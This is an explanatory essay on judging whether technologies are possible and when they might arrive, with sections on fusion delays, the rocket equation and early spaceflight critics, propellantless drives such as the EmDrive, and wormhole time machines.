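That last comparison makes ITER look somewhat worse than it is. The 2025 plasma would have been a brief test of an incomplete machine, whereas the 2034 start is planned to begin 27 months of research on a more complete one. Deuterium–tritium operation was delayed by only four years between the two plans, from 2035 to 2039.

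### Money or difficulty?

Many fusion researchers blame the delay on a lack of money. Their best evidence is a plan that the US Energy Research and Development Administration published in 1976. It projected a demonstration reactor in 1990 with the largest budget, in 2005 with a moderate one and never with the smallest. US spending later fell below even the smallest budget, so the lack of a reactor does not refute the plan's dates of 1990 and 2005.

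The tokamak records fit this explanation. Tokamaks reached their highest triple product in 1996 and their highest gain in 1997, and no government has since completed a larger machine that runs on deuterium and tritium. More money in the 1980s would probably have produced something like ITER much sooner.

Bhabha made his forecast before physicists understood how unstable hot plasmas are, so a lack of money does not explain his error. In 1958 British scientists announced that a machine called ZETA had probably achieved fusion in a hot plasma, but they withdrew the claim within months because the neutrons they had detected came from instabilities in the plasma. Wurzel and Hsu note that the difficulty of heating and controlling such plasmas drove the development of plasma physics as a discipline.

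NIF's delay is even harder to explain by funding, since Livermore had already built the laser when NIF missed its target date. Progress depended on details of the laser and the targets. *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes one change to the target capsule. The capsule's carbon shell contains tungsten to protect the fuel from early heating. In the old design, the tungsten layer had sharp edges, which could make shell material mix with the fuel. Researchers made the tungsten concentration rise and fall gradually instead, and the neutron yield was up to 2.2 times as high as in the closest comparable shot.

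ITER's latest delays have causes other than a shortage of money. ITER lists the pandemic, the difficulty of making components that nobody had made before, quality problems that required repairs, and overly optimistic planning. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* shows how such problems also raise the cost. Lack of money and technical difficulty are therefore hard to separate as explanations, since a more difficult machine costs more and governments are less willing to pay for a distant result.

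Underfunding probably explains a good part of the delay in magnetic fusion after 1980, but a power plant might still not exist by now even if governments had paid more. Wurzel and Hsu treat energy gain, economics and social acceptance as three equally important requirements. Physics Today lists unsolved problems for laser fusion, including mass-producing the capsules, firing the laser continually and making tritium.

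The Sun shows that physics permits fusion, the first factor in the probability decomposition, but not how soon people could build a fusion power plant. Fission power arrived much faster, even though nobody knew of a natural precedent when chemists in Berlin discovered in 1938 that uranium nuclei could split. Scientists found the remains of a natural chain reaction at Oklo in Gabon only in 1972, years after fission plants began supplying electricity, starting with a small Soviet one at Obninsk in 1954. Fission was easier to start because it needs no extreme temperature. The first reactor, a stack of graphite and uranium in Chicago, ran at about room temperature.

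## Spaceflight: a feasible technology with no natural precedent

Nature has precedents for parts of spaceflight, since the Moon orbits the Earth and squid propel themselves by squirting water backwards, but no organism has evolved the ability to launch itself into orbit. Early advocates of spaceflight therefore had to rely on calculation to argue that it was possible. They were right, although several respected scientists thought that calculation proved them wrong.

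The advocates did have an artificial precedent, since people had used rockets as fireworks and weapons for centuries. Johnson's *A Treatise on the Motion of Rockets* discusses William Moore's 1813 book on rocket motion, reputedly the first on the subject. These early rockets showed that the principle worked at low speeds, but not whether any known fuel could drive a rocket fast enough to reach space.

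### The rocket equation

A rocket moves by throwing part of its own mass backwards. Suppose a rocket of mass *m* expels a small mass of gas d*m* at speed *u*, measured relative to the rocket. Total momentum stays the same, so the rocket gains a little speed d*v* in the other direction:

*m* d*v* = *u* d*m*

Each kilogram of gas adds more speed as the rocket gets lighter. Adding up all the gains between the launch mass *m*₀ and the final mass *m*₁ gives the rocket equation,

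*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Solving it for the mass ratio, the launch mass divided by the final mass, gives

*m*₀/*m*₁ = e^(*v*/*u*)

A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 kilometres per second. A rocket loses roughly 1.6 kilometres per second to gravity and air resistance as it climbs, so it needs about 9.4 in total. A good engine that burns hydrogen with oxygen has an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second. With that engine, the rocket's mass at launch must be e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5, times its mass after burning its propellant. The hydrogen and oxygen therefore make up 88 per cent of the launch mass, leaving 12 per cent for the tanks, engines and payload.

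Because the relation is exponential, a rocket with a slower exhaust needs much more propellant. At 3 kilometres per second, roughly what kerosene and oxygen provide, the mass ratio rises to 23, which leaves about 4 per cent of the launch mass for everything except propellant.

### What Tsiolkovskiy had shown by 1903

Tsiolkovskiy (also spelled Tsiolkovsky) derived this equation in *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (1903) and used it to work out whether chemical fuels could take people off the Earth.

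He began by ruling out guns. If a cannon as tall as the Eiffel Tower fired a shell to a height of 300 kilometres, everything inside the shell would weigh about a thousand times as much as usual during the firing. A rocket can build up its speed gradually, so its passengers could survive.

Hydrogen and oxygen release 3,825 calories for each gram of water they form. Tsiolkovskiy calculated that if all this energy went into the motion of the exhaust, the gas would leave at 5,700 metres per second. With that exhaust speed, a rocket carrying three times its empty mass in propellant would almost reach orbital speed, and one carrying six times its empty mass could almost escape Earth's gravity. He also calculated that if the engine's thrust is ten times the rocket's weight, a vertical climb loses a tenth of the speed to gravity, and a slanting climb wastes less energy.

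His exhaust speed was too high, because real engines do not turn all the chemical energy into directed motion. With the modern figures above, the propellant must weigh about 7.5 times as much as everything else, not three times. He also repeated a report, which proved false, that iron becomes many times stronger at the temperature of liquid air, and he hoped that undiscovered light elements would release far more energy than hydrogen, but his main result did not depend on either idea.

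Tsiolkovskiy had shown that known fuels contain enough energy for spaceflight, but not that anyone could build light enough tanks or an engine that would survive its own heat. He admitted that the problem needed a thousand times more work than he had done. Returning to Earth was also difficult, because a rocket that needs five times its empty mass in propellant to reach a certain speed needs 35 times its empty mass to reach that speed and then cancel it. Spacecraft now avoid carrying most of this extra propellant by using the atmosphere as a brake.

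### Staging

Tsiolkovskiy's 1903 article describes only a single rocket, although Fourmilab's review of Drexler's book *Radical Abundance* credits him with showing by that year that a multistage rocket could reach orbit. The American physicist Robert Goddard patented a multistage design in 1914, and Tsiolkovskiy published his own analysis of "rocket trains" in 1929.

Harper (1946), in *Dawn of the Space Age*, describes how staging works. A large carrier rocket lifts a smaller one and releases it at top speed, and the smaller rocket then adds its own speed to the carrier's. The carrier's empty tanks and heavy engines fall away, so no more fuel goes into accelerating them.

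The rocket equation shows how much this helps. The table below gives the payload, in tonnes, that a rocket weighing 100 tonnes at launch could put into orbit if its stages shared the 9.4 kilometres per second equally. The second column gives the share of each stage's own mass that is tank, engine and structure rather than propellant.

| Exhaust speed | Structure | One stage | Two stages | Three stages |
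|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 km/s | 10% | 2.0 | 7.3 | 8.2 |
| 4.4 km/s | 15% | none | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| 3.0 km/s | 10% | none | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3.0 km/s | 15% | none | 0.5 | 1.3 |

A single-stage rocket reaches orbit only with the best fuel and light tanks, and then carries little. A three-stage rocket can deliver more than a tonne even with a slow exhaust and heavy tanks. Staging therefore makes the case for spaceflight much stronger, because the case no longer depends on an excellent engine or an unusually light structure.

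### Bickerton's calculation

In 1926 Alexander Bickerton, whom Darling describes as a somewhat eccentric New Zealand astronomer, published what he thought was proof that shooting a projectile at the Moon was impossible. Clarke quotes it in the chapter of *Profiles of the Future* that Arsov transcribes.

Bickerton wrote that a projectile needs a speed of 7 miles per second to escape the Earth's gravity, and that a gram moving at that speed has 15,180 calories of energy. Nitroglycerine, "our most violent explosive", contains less than 1,500 calories per gram. Even with nothing to carry, it has only a tenth of the energy it needs to escape, so Bickerton concluded that the proposal was "basically impossible".

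Both of his figures are about right, and nitroglycerine does not hold enough energy to lift its own mass out of Earth's gravity. But he wrongly assumed that the fuel has to escape along with the payload. A rocket burns its fuel on the way and leaves the exhaust behind, so the energy of many grams of fuel can go into one gram of payload.

Clarke replied that Bickerton's figures only mean using at least ten pounds of nitroglycerine for each pound of payload. The true number is higher because the exhaust carries away some of the energy. If all of nitroglycerine's energy went into the exhaust, the gas would leave at about 3.5 kilometres per second. By the rocket equation, each pound of payload would then need about 23 pounds of explosive, ignoring the weight of the tanks and the speed lost to gravity during the climb. The payload would get about 44 per cent of the energy. Tsiolkovskiy calculated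 this share in 1903 and found that it peaks at 65 per cent, when the propellant weighs four times as much as the rest of the rocket.

Clarke also objected to the choice of nitroglycerine. A rocket fuel needs a lot of energy per gram, but it does not need to release it violently, and kerosene with liquid oxygen has more energy per gram than nitroglycerine. This is true, but it does not refute Bickerton's argument on its own. Even hydrogen and oxygen hold only about a quarter of the 15,180 calories per gram that Bickerton said was needed, so by his reasoning no chemical rocket could leave the Earth.

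The argument reappeared after his death. In 1935 Kickshaws, who wrote the New Zealand newspaper column *Random Notes*, used almost the same numbers, with dynamite in place of nitroglycerine, and also called the proposition "basically impossible". Kickshaws thought a Moon shot would have to wait for an explosive some fifty times as powerful as any then known. In 1959 the Soviet probe Luna 2 hit the Moon. Clarke writes that several hundred tons of kerosene and liquid oxygen launched its half-ton payload.

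Bickerton mistook an apparent barrier for a physical one. Conservation of energy would rule out a rocket to the Moon only if the rocket had to carry all its fuel the whole way. Hein, Jankovic and Condat (2017), in *Breakthrough Technologies*, describe a similar mistake about inertial navigation, which tracks a vehicle's position from its own accelerations without outside signals. The physicist George Gamow objected that, according to general relativity, instruments in a sealed box cannot distinguish acceleration from gravity, so their errors would grow quickly. Engineers solved the problem by having the system calculate its position on a model of the round Earth and continually adjust the instruments to match. Gamow's principle was correct, but he had not allowed for the information about the Earth that designers could build into the box.

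### Pushing against nothing

The New York Times made a cruder mistake on 13 January 1920, after Goddard had proposed rockets that could rise above the atmosphere and perhaps reach the Moon. In an editorial quoted in Gizmodo's *The Greatest Newspaper Correction Ever Written*, the paper claimed that a rocket needs "something better than a vacuum against which to react", and that Goddard seemed not to know the physics taught "daily in high schools".

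A rocket pushes against its own exhaust. The derivation of the rocket equation uses only the momentum of the rocket and its gas, not the surrounding air. Air reduces the thrust because its pressure hinders the gas as it expands out of the nozzle. Tsiolkovskiy was unsure about the effect of air, thinking that it might give the exhaust some support but that its pressure would also interfere with the expansion.

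Goddard (1921) settled the matter by experiment, reporting in *That Moon Rocket Proposition* that the thrust was greater at one fifteen-hundredth of normal air pressure than at normal pressure. He also answered a critic who expected the rocket to burn up in the air. Under his flight plan, it would stay below 2,000 feet per second for the first 20 miles and would reach 6.4 miles per second only above 700 miles, where there is almost no air to heat it.

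Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket on 16 March 1926, the same year as Bickerton's calculation. It weighed 10 pounds and rose 41 feet. On 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 took off for the Moon (Pillar to Post, 2017), The New York Times printed its correction, which said that further investigation had confirmed Isaac Newton's findings.

Some scientists continued to reject spaceflight long after Goddard's experiments. In 1936 the astronomer Richard van der Riet Woolley reviewed a book on rockets for *Nature* and dismissed the idea as "essentially impracticable". The book noted that experts had once thought aeroplanes impossible, and Woolley replied that the analogy might mislead. He had a point, since the success of one machine doesn't prove that another will work, but he could have checked the physics directly. In 1956, the year before Sputnik was launched, he called space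 travel "utter bilge" as the new Astronomer Royal.

Clarke also mocks Vannevar Bush, who had led the American scientific war effort, but Bush's error was smaller. In December 1945 Bush told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket accurate enough to hit a city was "impossible for many years", because nobody knew how to build one. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile less than twelve years later, sooner than Bush expected, but he had not said that any law of physics prevented it.

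### Exploratory engineering

Drexler uses rocketry as the model for exploratory engineering, in which an engineer designs something to understand what future factories could make, rather than to produce it in an existing factory. The design can go beyond present tools but not beyond present knowledge, because the analysis is useful only if reliable models already cover everything in it.

Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes Drexler on the prospects for spaceflight in the early twentieth century. Nobody had the expertise or metalworking techniques to build a large space rocket, but physicists understood rocket propulsion well, and engineers could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures fairly accurately. According to Drexler, engineers who studied the question were therefore confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach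 orbit.

The purpose of the work affects the choice of design. A manufacturer wants a product that is cheap and performs well, and can test a prototype to find what the theory missed. An exploratory engineer cannot test a prototype, so they pick the design that is easiest to analyse, even if it is clumsy and wasteful. They also avoid parts that depend on poorly understood effects, and leave wide margins for the remaining uncertainty. For a rocket, this could mean assuming heavy tanks and a slow exhaust, as in the last row of the table, and checking that some payload still reaches orbit.

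The German-speaking rocket pioneer Hermann Oberth worked in much this way. In the introduction to *Rockets in Planetary Space* (1923), he explains that he does not need to calculate exactly how high a rocket would climb if he can show that it meets the minimum requirement. He used simplified formulas and often estimated the error. He aimed to show that such machines are possible, without describing any particular model in detail.

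If an analysis of this kind succeeds, future engineers should be able to do at least as well as the clumsy design, and they may do much better. Drexler applied the method at greatest length in *Nanosystems*, his 1992 book on molecular machinery. The abstract of his 2013 Oxford Martin School lecture, *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology*, says that the method answers a "limited yet illuminating range of questions".

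Physical analysis can show that a technology is possible, but not when it will arrive. Drexler describes the subject as the "timeless implications of known physical law", in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler* on Overcoming Bias. Hanson accepts the physical analysis but points out that it is little help in predicting how fast people will acquire the abilities it describes. They could arrive in a few centuries at present rates of growth, or take millennia if growth slows. Hanson accuses Drexler of forgetting this when he suggests that advanced nanotechnology might arrive soon and suddenly.

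### Designs that nobody can test

Critics of exploratory engineering worry that a design may contain a fatal flaw that only a working machine would reveal. The computer scientist Nick Szabo calls such designs "theoretical technology". Enthusiasts say a device is feasible because the theory allows it, while practising engineers say it is infeasible because they cannot build it, and no experiment settles the disagreement. As Hein and colleagues report, Szabo therefore wants a "falsifiable design". Designers should also map the uncertainties in their proposal and plan a series of experiments to reduce them gradually.

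Drexler's method addresses part of this objection, since it avoids poorly understood effects and leaves wide margins for error. Engineers can also test some parts of a machine before they can test the whole. Goddard could not fly to the Moon in 1921, but he could fire a small rocket in a vacuum chamber and show that it produced thrust there.

Margins protect only against errors in quantities the designer knows are important. Neither Tsiolkovskiy nor Oberth could have predicted by calculation that burning in large engines can become unstable, creating pressure waves that can destroy the engine within a fraction of a second. American engineers ran into this problem with the huge F-1 engine for the Saturn V Moon rocket. They solved it largely by trial and error, fitting metal baffles to the plate that sprayed propellant into the combustion chamber.

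The flaw was not fatal, and a designer who had failed to fix it could have used more engines of a smaller size, as Soviet designers often did. A lower bound is safest when each job can be done in several ways, because a hidden flaw would then have to affect all of them. It is much weaker when a design depends entirely on one untested part. Szabo's requirement is most useful for such designs, since it directs the first experiments to the part that could make the whole proposal unworkable.

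### Is rocketry a fair sample?

People remember Tsiolkovskiy because rockets flew. If the same kind of analysis had supported a hundred other machines that failed, few readers would know about them, and one famous success would be weak evidence for the method. The historian McCray (2012) studies some of these "past futures", built around radical technologies that became notorious but did not necessarily succeed.

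A good test case in Fourmilab's review is a particle accelerator that circles the equator. The reviewer has little doubt that people could build one, given unlimited money and a few decades. The physics is familiar, since the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva already steers protons round a 27-kilometre ring. The equatorial ring would be about 1,500 times as long and would have to cross oceans, and nobody is likely to build it.

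This is no evidence that the accelerator is impossible, but it is a reason not to treat verdicts of possibility as forecasts. Drexler writes in *Drexler's Law* that "Physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law", but accelerators have stopped far short of those limits. The United States began building the Superconducting Super Collider, with a ring of about 87 kilometres, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 because of its cost.

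A fair test of exploratory engineering would count the designs that careful analysts called possible but that later turned out to break a physical law. Nobody seems to have made this count, and it would be difficult because nobody can observe whether an unbuilt machine would fail. Rocketry is therefore good evidence that the method can work, but it can't be used to estimate how often the method works.

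Rocketry is an even less typical guide to what gets built. Governments paid for large rockets mainly to carry bombs. Germany developed the V-2 as a weapon with a range of about 200 miles, and the rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957 was a modified Soviet intercontinental missile.

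## Propellantless engines and time travel: barriers of different strength

Engineers have long wanted a "space drive", an engine that needs no propellant. According to *Progress in revolutionary propulsion physics* (2011), the energy such an engine needs for a trip would grow only with the square of the speed, while the energy a rocket needs grows exponentially.

An engine that expels nothing and pushes on nothing outside itself would violate the conservation of momentum, though several inventors claim to have built one. There are more objections to a machine for travelling into the past, but the physics behind them is less well established.

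### Why an engine has to push on something

Momentum is mass multiplied by velocity, and the total momentum of a group of objects changes only when something outside the group pushes on it. If a woman walks towards the front of a canoe on still water, the canoe slides backwards under her and stops when she stops. Likewise, the parts of a sealed engine in empty space can spin, shake or bounce microwaves around, but whenever one part pushes on another, the other pushes back equally hard, so the engine as a whole gains no momentum.

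*Engineering the Zero-Point Field and Polarizable Vacuum For Interstellar Flight* (2010), a paper sympathetic to exotic propulsion, gives a version of this rule that applies to any mechanism. If an isolated system starts at rest, its centre of mass-energy, which is calculated from light and heat as well as matter, cannot move unless outside forces act on it. A space drive must therefore move something else in the universe the opposite way, and its inventor has to identify what that is.

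Some drives without propellant meet this condition. Light carries momentum, so a lamp that shines backwards pushes itself forwards. The thrust of such a photon rocket is its power divided by the speed of light, or 3.3 micronewtons per kilowatt. Higgins (2015), in *Reconciling a Reactionless Propulsive Drive with the First Law of Thermodynamics*, calculates that a laser pointer left on in space would gain about a tenth of a millimetre per second before its battery ran out. A magnetic drive can instead push against a planet's magnetic field. Pultarova (2026), in *Acceleration without fuel*, reports the first orbital tests of such a thruster, which uses superconducting magnets. The Earth takes up the opposite momentum, so momentum is conserved, but the thruster works only within a magnetic field.

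Momentum conservation also has theoretical support. In 1918 the German mathematician Emmy Noether proved a theorem that applies to a class of theories including all the fundamental ones now in use. In these theories, momentum is conserved if the laws of physics are the same everywhere, and energy is conserved if they are the same at all times. A sealed engine that moved itself would therefore be evidence that the laws of physics differ from place to place.

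Conservation laws have survived several apparent violations. In the 1920s the electrons from some radioactive decays seemed to carry away too little energy, and the physicist Niels Bohr was prepared to give up exact energy conservation. Wolfgang Pauli suggested in 1930 that an unseen particle took the rest, and experimenters detected that particle, the neutrino, in 1956. Later, the Pioneer 10 and 11 space probes slowed down slightly more than gravity could explain as they left the solar system. In 2012 researchers traced the extra force, about 0.2 micronewtons on each probe, to heat that the probes radiated unevenly. Each probe emitted about 60 watts more radiation forwards than backwards, so it acted as a weak photon rocket that slowed itself down.

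### The EmDrive

The British engineer Roger Shawyer introduced the EmDrive in 2001. It is a closed metal cone with its tip cut off, which a transmitter fills with microwaves. Shawyer argued that the microwaves press harder on the wide end than on the narrow end, producing a net thrust. Wu (2018) replies in *Comments on theoretical foundation of EM Drive* that the forces on all the walls add up to zero. The waves also push outwards on the sloping side wall, and part of that push points towards the narrow end. A sealed bottle of compressed gas stays still for the same reason, even if its base is much wider than its neck.

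Eagleworks, a small NASA laboratory in Houston, tested the device anyway. The team mounted a copper cone 23 centimetres long on a balance arm in a vacuum chamber and measured how far the arm swung when the microwaves came on. In 2016, *Measurement of Impulsive Thrust from a Closed Radio Frequency Cavity in Vacuum*, by White, March and colleagues, reported eighteen runs at 40, 60 and 80 watts, nine with the cone facing each way. Every run showed a force towards the narrow end, ranging from 30 to 128 micronewtons. The largest was about the weight of 13 milligrams. The team put the thrust at 1.2 millinewtons per kilowatt, compared with 0.0033 for a photon rocket.

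White and his colleagues called the campaign "an exercise in existence proof". A confirmed thrust would have shown that a propellantless engine is possible, whatever the theoretical objections, but the arm could have moved for reasons other than thrust.

The team knew that one of these was heat. When the amplifier's aluminium heat sink warmed up and expanded, it shifted the device's centre of gravity and changed the arm's resting position. In a vacuum this effect was slightly larger than the supposed thrust. It also pointed the same way as the thrust whichever way the cone faced, so turning the cone round could not separate the two. The team expected heat to act gradually, so they looked for thrust as a sudden change of slope in the arm's movement. Yet in one 60-watt run described in detail, the force took about 20 seconds to reach its peak, a delay they attributed to the heavy load on the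 arm.

The measurements were also less regular than the single figure of 1.2 suggests. The six runs at about 60 watts gave forces from 43 to 128 micronewtons, although the team put the uncertainty of each measurement at only 6 micronewtons. With the cone facing forwards, the average force was slightly lower at 80 watts than at 60.

Martin Tajmar's group at the Dresden University of Technology built its own copy of the NASA device. The group first blamed "some electromagnetic interaction" (National Geographic, 2018) for the force it measured, but later traced the force to heat. *In a comprehensive new test, the EmDrive fails to generate any thrust* (2021) gives Tajmar's explanation that the warm engine warped the fastenings holding it to the balance, which shifted the balance's zero point. The group measured a force similar to NASA's, but it disappeared when they hung the engine differently.

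The article also accuses White's team of cherry-picking random fluctuations. A systematic error such as heating fits the published results better, because all eighteen runs pointed the same way and random fluctuations would have varied in direction.

The Dresden group published its final results in *High-Accuracy Thrust Measurements of the EMDrive and Elimination of False-Positive Effects* (2021). Its new balance held the thruster on a bearing below the suspension point, which removed most of the drift from heat, and an onboard battery pack replaced the outside power supply. The group found no thrust over a wide range of frequencies. Any remaining force must be weaker than the push from light of the same power. White's figure is about 360 times that limit.

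### Constant thrust and free energy

Defenders of space drives often answer the momentum objection by suggesting that the device pushes on something unfamiliar. Higgins therefore argues from conservation of energy, which does not depend on how the drive works.

Suppose a drive uses power *P* and produces a constant thrust *F* on a vehicle of mass *m*. After a time *t* the vehicle moves at *v* = *Ft*/*m*, so its kinetic energy is

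½*mv*² = *F*²*t*²/2*m*

The drive has used an energy of only *Pt*. Kinetic energy grows with the square of the time while the energy supplied grows in proportion to it, so the vehicle must eventually have more energy than the drive has used. The two are equal when *t* = 2*mP*/*F*², at a speed of

*v* = 2*P*/*F*

At 1.2 millinewtons per kilowatt, this speed is about 1,700 kilometres per second. Braking the vehicle from a higher speed and recovering its energy would return more energy than was put in. That would make the drive a perpetual motion machine of the first kind, one that creates energy.

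A 100-kilogram probe with a one-kilowatt drive would need about 4,400 years to reach 1,700 kilometres per second, but some claims for the EmDrive's thrust were much larger. At 0.4 newtons per kilowatt, the break-even speed, above which a vehicle has more kinetic energy than its drive has used, is only 5 kilometres per second. Higgins imagines a 100-kilogram vehicle with a gigawatt of power on an airless track 10 kilometres long. It would reach the end in just over two seconds with 4 gigajoules of kinetic energy, having used only 2.2 gigajoules.

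The drive would violate conservation of energy even below the break-even speed, because speed depends on the observer. For an observer who sees the vehicle moving at speed *w* when the drive starts, its kinetic energy rises at a rate of *Fw*. If *w* is greater than *P/F*, this rate exceeds *P* from the start. A drive that emits nothing can therefore conserve energy for every observer only if its thrust is zero.

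A fast rocket can gain kinetic energy more quickly than its fuel releases energy. This doesn't violate conservation of energy, because the difference comes from kinetic energy that the propellant already had and loses as it leaves. Higgins shows that a photon rocket barely satisfies the same law, since its kinetic energy approaches the energy supplied only as it nears the speed of light. Any drive that takes in only energy could create energy if it gave more thrust per watt than a photon rocket.

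The remaining defence is that thrust per watt falls as the vehicle speeds up. This is true of a car, which pushes on the road, and of a magnetic thruster near the Earth, but the speed must be measured relative to something outside the vehicle. White's team suggested the quantum vacuum, the lowest-energy state of empty space, in which fields still fluctuate. But the vacuum looks the same to observers moving at any constant speed, so a vehicle has no speed relative to it. *Can the quantum vacuum be used as a reaction medium* (2014) uses this symmetry to show that the vacuum's net momentum is zero. The paper also considers making new particles from energy and throwing them backwards. Physical law allows this, but it gives less thrust per watt than shining a lamp backwards, because much of the energy goes into the particles' mass.

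The French Academy of Sciences stopped examining perpetual motion machines in 1775, about seventy years before physicists formulated the conservation of energy. That law rules out any machine that produces energy from nothing. A perpetual motion machine of the second kind, such as a ship powered only by the heat of the sea, would conserve energy but turn heat from its surroundings entirely into work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. According to the second law, the entropy of an isolated system, roughly the number of ways its atoms could be arranged without any visible difference, almost never falls. Experimenters have watched microscopic beads violate this law for a second or two, but the chance that anything the size of an engine will do so is negligible.

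### Claims since the EmDrive

Work on the EMDrive has continued despite the null result. *Nonlinear Scalar Interactions in the EMDrive* (2026) proposes that an extra field could make the cavity produce far more thrust than light does. The paper describes the device as a closed system that emits no photons, so Higgins's argument applies to it in full. The Dresden tests also found no thrust for the theory to explain.

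Other inventors use electric fields. The idea goes back about a century to a patent for a high-voltage capacitor that supposedly moved towards its positive side. Physicists soon found that the capacitor was blowing air, because charged particles leaked from it and pushed on the surrounding gas. *In-Depth Search for a Coupling between Gravity and Electromagnetism with Steady Fields* (2024) reports that later tests with solid capacitors that did not leak showed no unexplained force down to about 3 micronewtons.

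Charles Buhler, a former NASA engineer, claims that devices made by his company, Exodus Propulsion Technologies, can lift more than their own weight with electric fields alone. Some of them weigh about 30 to 40 grams, according to OKDiario's *A former NASA engineer says his propellant-free engine can beat Earth’s gravity*. Lifting that weight would take a force about 100,000 times the limit from the capacitor tests. Those tests used different devices, so they do not strictly refute his claim. But by May 2026 no outside laboratory had published a replication with its own equipment.

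A test in orbit would avoid some of the problems of a laboratory balance. The company IVO put an electric drive on the satellite Barry-1, which launched in November 2023. Jon Beam of Rogue Space Systems, which operated the satellite, wrote that his team lost contact after two months, before they had a chance to switch the drive on.

Some proposals respect the conservation laws. A mirror that shakes fast enough can turn fluctuations of the quantum vacuum into real photons, and if more of them leave on one side, the mirror recoils, which makes it another photon rocket. According to *Propellantless space exploration* (2025), the resulting acceleration would be extremely small with current technology.

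### Travel to the future

Moving clocks run slow, so a traveller who flies fast enough and returns will find that more time has passed at home. If the home clocks record a time *t*, a traveller moving at speed *v* ages by

*t*√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

At 86.6 per cent of the speed of light, a traveller ages half as fast as people at home. Gravity has a similar effect, so clocks lower down run more slowly than clocks higher up.

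In 1971 Joseph Hafele and Richard Keating flew four atomic clocks round the world on airliners. The clocks lost 59 nanoseconds on the eastward trip and gained 273 on the westward one, which agreed with relativity within the margin of error. At the European laboratory CERN in 1977, short-lived particles called muons circled a ring at 99.94 per cent of the speed of light and lasted about 29 times as long as muons at rest. Clocks on GPS satellites would run ahead of clocks on the ground by about 38 microseconds a day if engineers did not correct for the effects of speed and gravity. The cosmonaut Gennady Padalka, who spent 879 days in orbit, is about a fiftieth of a second younger than he would have been if he had stayed on Earth.

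Travel to the future therefore has precedents, although a fiftieth of a second is far short of a century. Travelling a century ahead would require much more speed but no new physics. None of these measurements supports travel to the past, because in every case all clocks show the traveller arriving after the departure.

### Closed timelike curves

Physicists draw an object's whole history as a line through space and time. The line is timelike if the object always moves more slowly than nearby light. In flat spacetime a timelike line can never return to its own past, but matter curves spacetime, and enough curvature can change the directions in which light can travel. A traveller on a closed timelike curve would always move forwards by their own clock and never overtake light, yet would arrive back at the event where the trip began.

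In 1949 the logician Kurt Gödel found a solution of Einstein's equations that contains such loops. His universe does not expand, and all the matter in it rotates. Far enough from any observer, the rotation tips the paths of light so strongly that a traveller on a wide enough circular trip would return before leaving. The traveller would have to move at more than 71 per cent of the speed of light.

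Gödel's solution does not describe our universe, which expands and shows no sign of rotating. It also contains time loops from the start, so it doesn't show how to build one. But it proves that Einstein's equations alone do not rule out time travel. If anything does rule it out, it must be the kinds of matter that exist, the way the universe began or quantum theory.

### How to turn a wormhole into a time machine

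In 1988 Michael Morris, Kip Thorne and Ulvi Yurtsever described how an advanced civilisation might make a loop where none existed before. Their method starts with a wormhole, a tunnel through spacetime whose two mouths may be far apart outside but are close together along the tunnel.

1. In year 0 both mouths, A and B, are at home, and clocks beside them agree.
2. The builders leave A at home and send B away at 86.6 per cent of the speed of light. After ten years by the home clock, B stops 8.66 light-years away. Its own clock has advanced only five years.
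3. Nothing has happened to the tunnel, so a person looking through it still sees the two clocks agree. Anyone who enters B when its clock reads year 5 comes out of A when A's clock reads year 5. In the outside world, however, B's clock reached year 5 only in year 10. A trip through the tunnel from B to A therefore goes back five years.
4. This does not yet allow a visit to one's own past. A traveller who leaves A needs at least 8.66 years to reach B through ordinary space, and the tunnel takes back only five of them.
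5. The builders slowly bring the mouths closer together, which hardly changes the five-year difference. Once the mouths are less than five light-years apart, a fast traveller can make the round trip and arrive before leaving.

Suppose the mouths are four light-years apart and the traveller leaves A in year 20 at 95 per cent of the speed of light. She reaches B after 4.2 years, steps through and comes out of A about nine months before she left.

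A time machine built from a wormhole could not take anyone to a time before it was ready, so the absence of visitors from the future does not count against this design. Its builders would need to start with a wormhole that a person can pass through, and nobody has ever observed one.

### Negative energy

Light rays draw together as they enter a wormhole and spread apart as they come out. The gravity of ordinary matter pulls rays together, so the throat needs something that makes them spread. Under general relativity, that material must have negative energy, meaning less energy than empty space.

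Quantum theory permits some negative energy. In the Casimir effect, two metal plates held very close together exclude some of the vacuum's fluctuations, leaving the space between them with slightly less energy than ordinary empty space. With a gap of one thousandth of a millimetre, the deficit is about 0.0004 joules per cubic metre. Holding open a wormhole throat about one metre across would take negative energy equivalent to roughly the mass of Jupiter.

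Quantum theory also limits how much negative energy can last. The physicists Lawrence Ford and Thomas Roman derived limits called quantum inequalities. In one simple case, if an observer averages the energy density over a time of about τ, the result can't be lower than

−3ħ/(32π²*c*³τ⁴)

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Doubling the time reduces the permitted negative energy by a factor of 16. In 1996 Ford and Roman applied the limits to wormholes. They found that a wormhole must either be hardly larger than the smallest lengths in physics or squeeze its negative energy into an extremely thin layer. For a throat one metre across, the layer could be no thicker than about 10⁻²¹ metres, a millionth of the size of a proton.

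The quantum inequalities are theorems, but they cover fields that do not interact with one another, in spacetime that is nearly flat over the distance light travels in the averaging time. Real fields do interact, but nobody has found a way to use this gap in the theorems to hold a large wormhole open. In 2018 Juan Maldacena, Alexey Milekhin and Fedor Popov described a wormhole that quantum effects could keep open, but going through it takes longer than travelling between its mouths through the space outside.

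### Chronology protection

In 1992 Stephen Hawking conjectured that the laws of physics prevent closed timelike curves from appearing. He supported this with a theorem and an argument about quantum fields.

According to the theorem, making a time machine in a limited region of an otherwise ordinary, infinite universe requires negative energy. The theorem follows from general relativity and covers every such design, not just wormholes. But it doesn't prohibit time machines, because negative energy exists.

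The quantum argument concerns the moment when the machine starts to work, which in the example above is when the mouths are exactly five light-years apart. A flash of light can then leave A, travel to B, pass through the tunnel and arrive back at A at the instant it left. The vacuum's fluctuations can take the same path repeatedly, adding to themselves each time. In calculations for several designs, their energy grows without limit as that moment approaches, which might destroy the wormhole.

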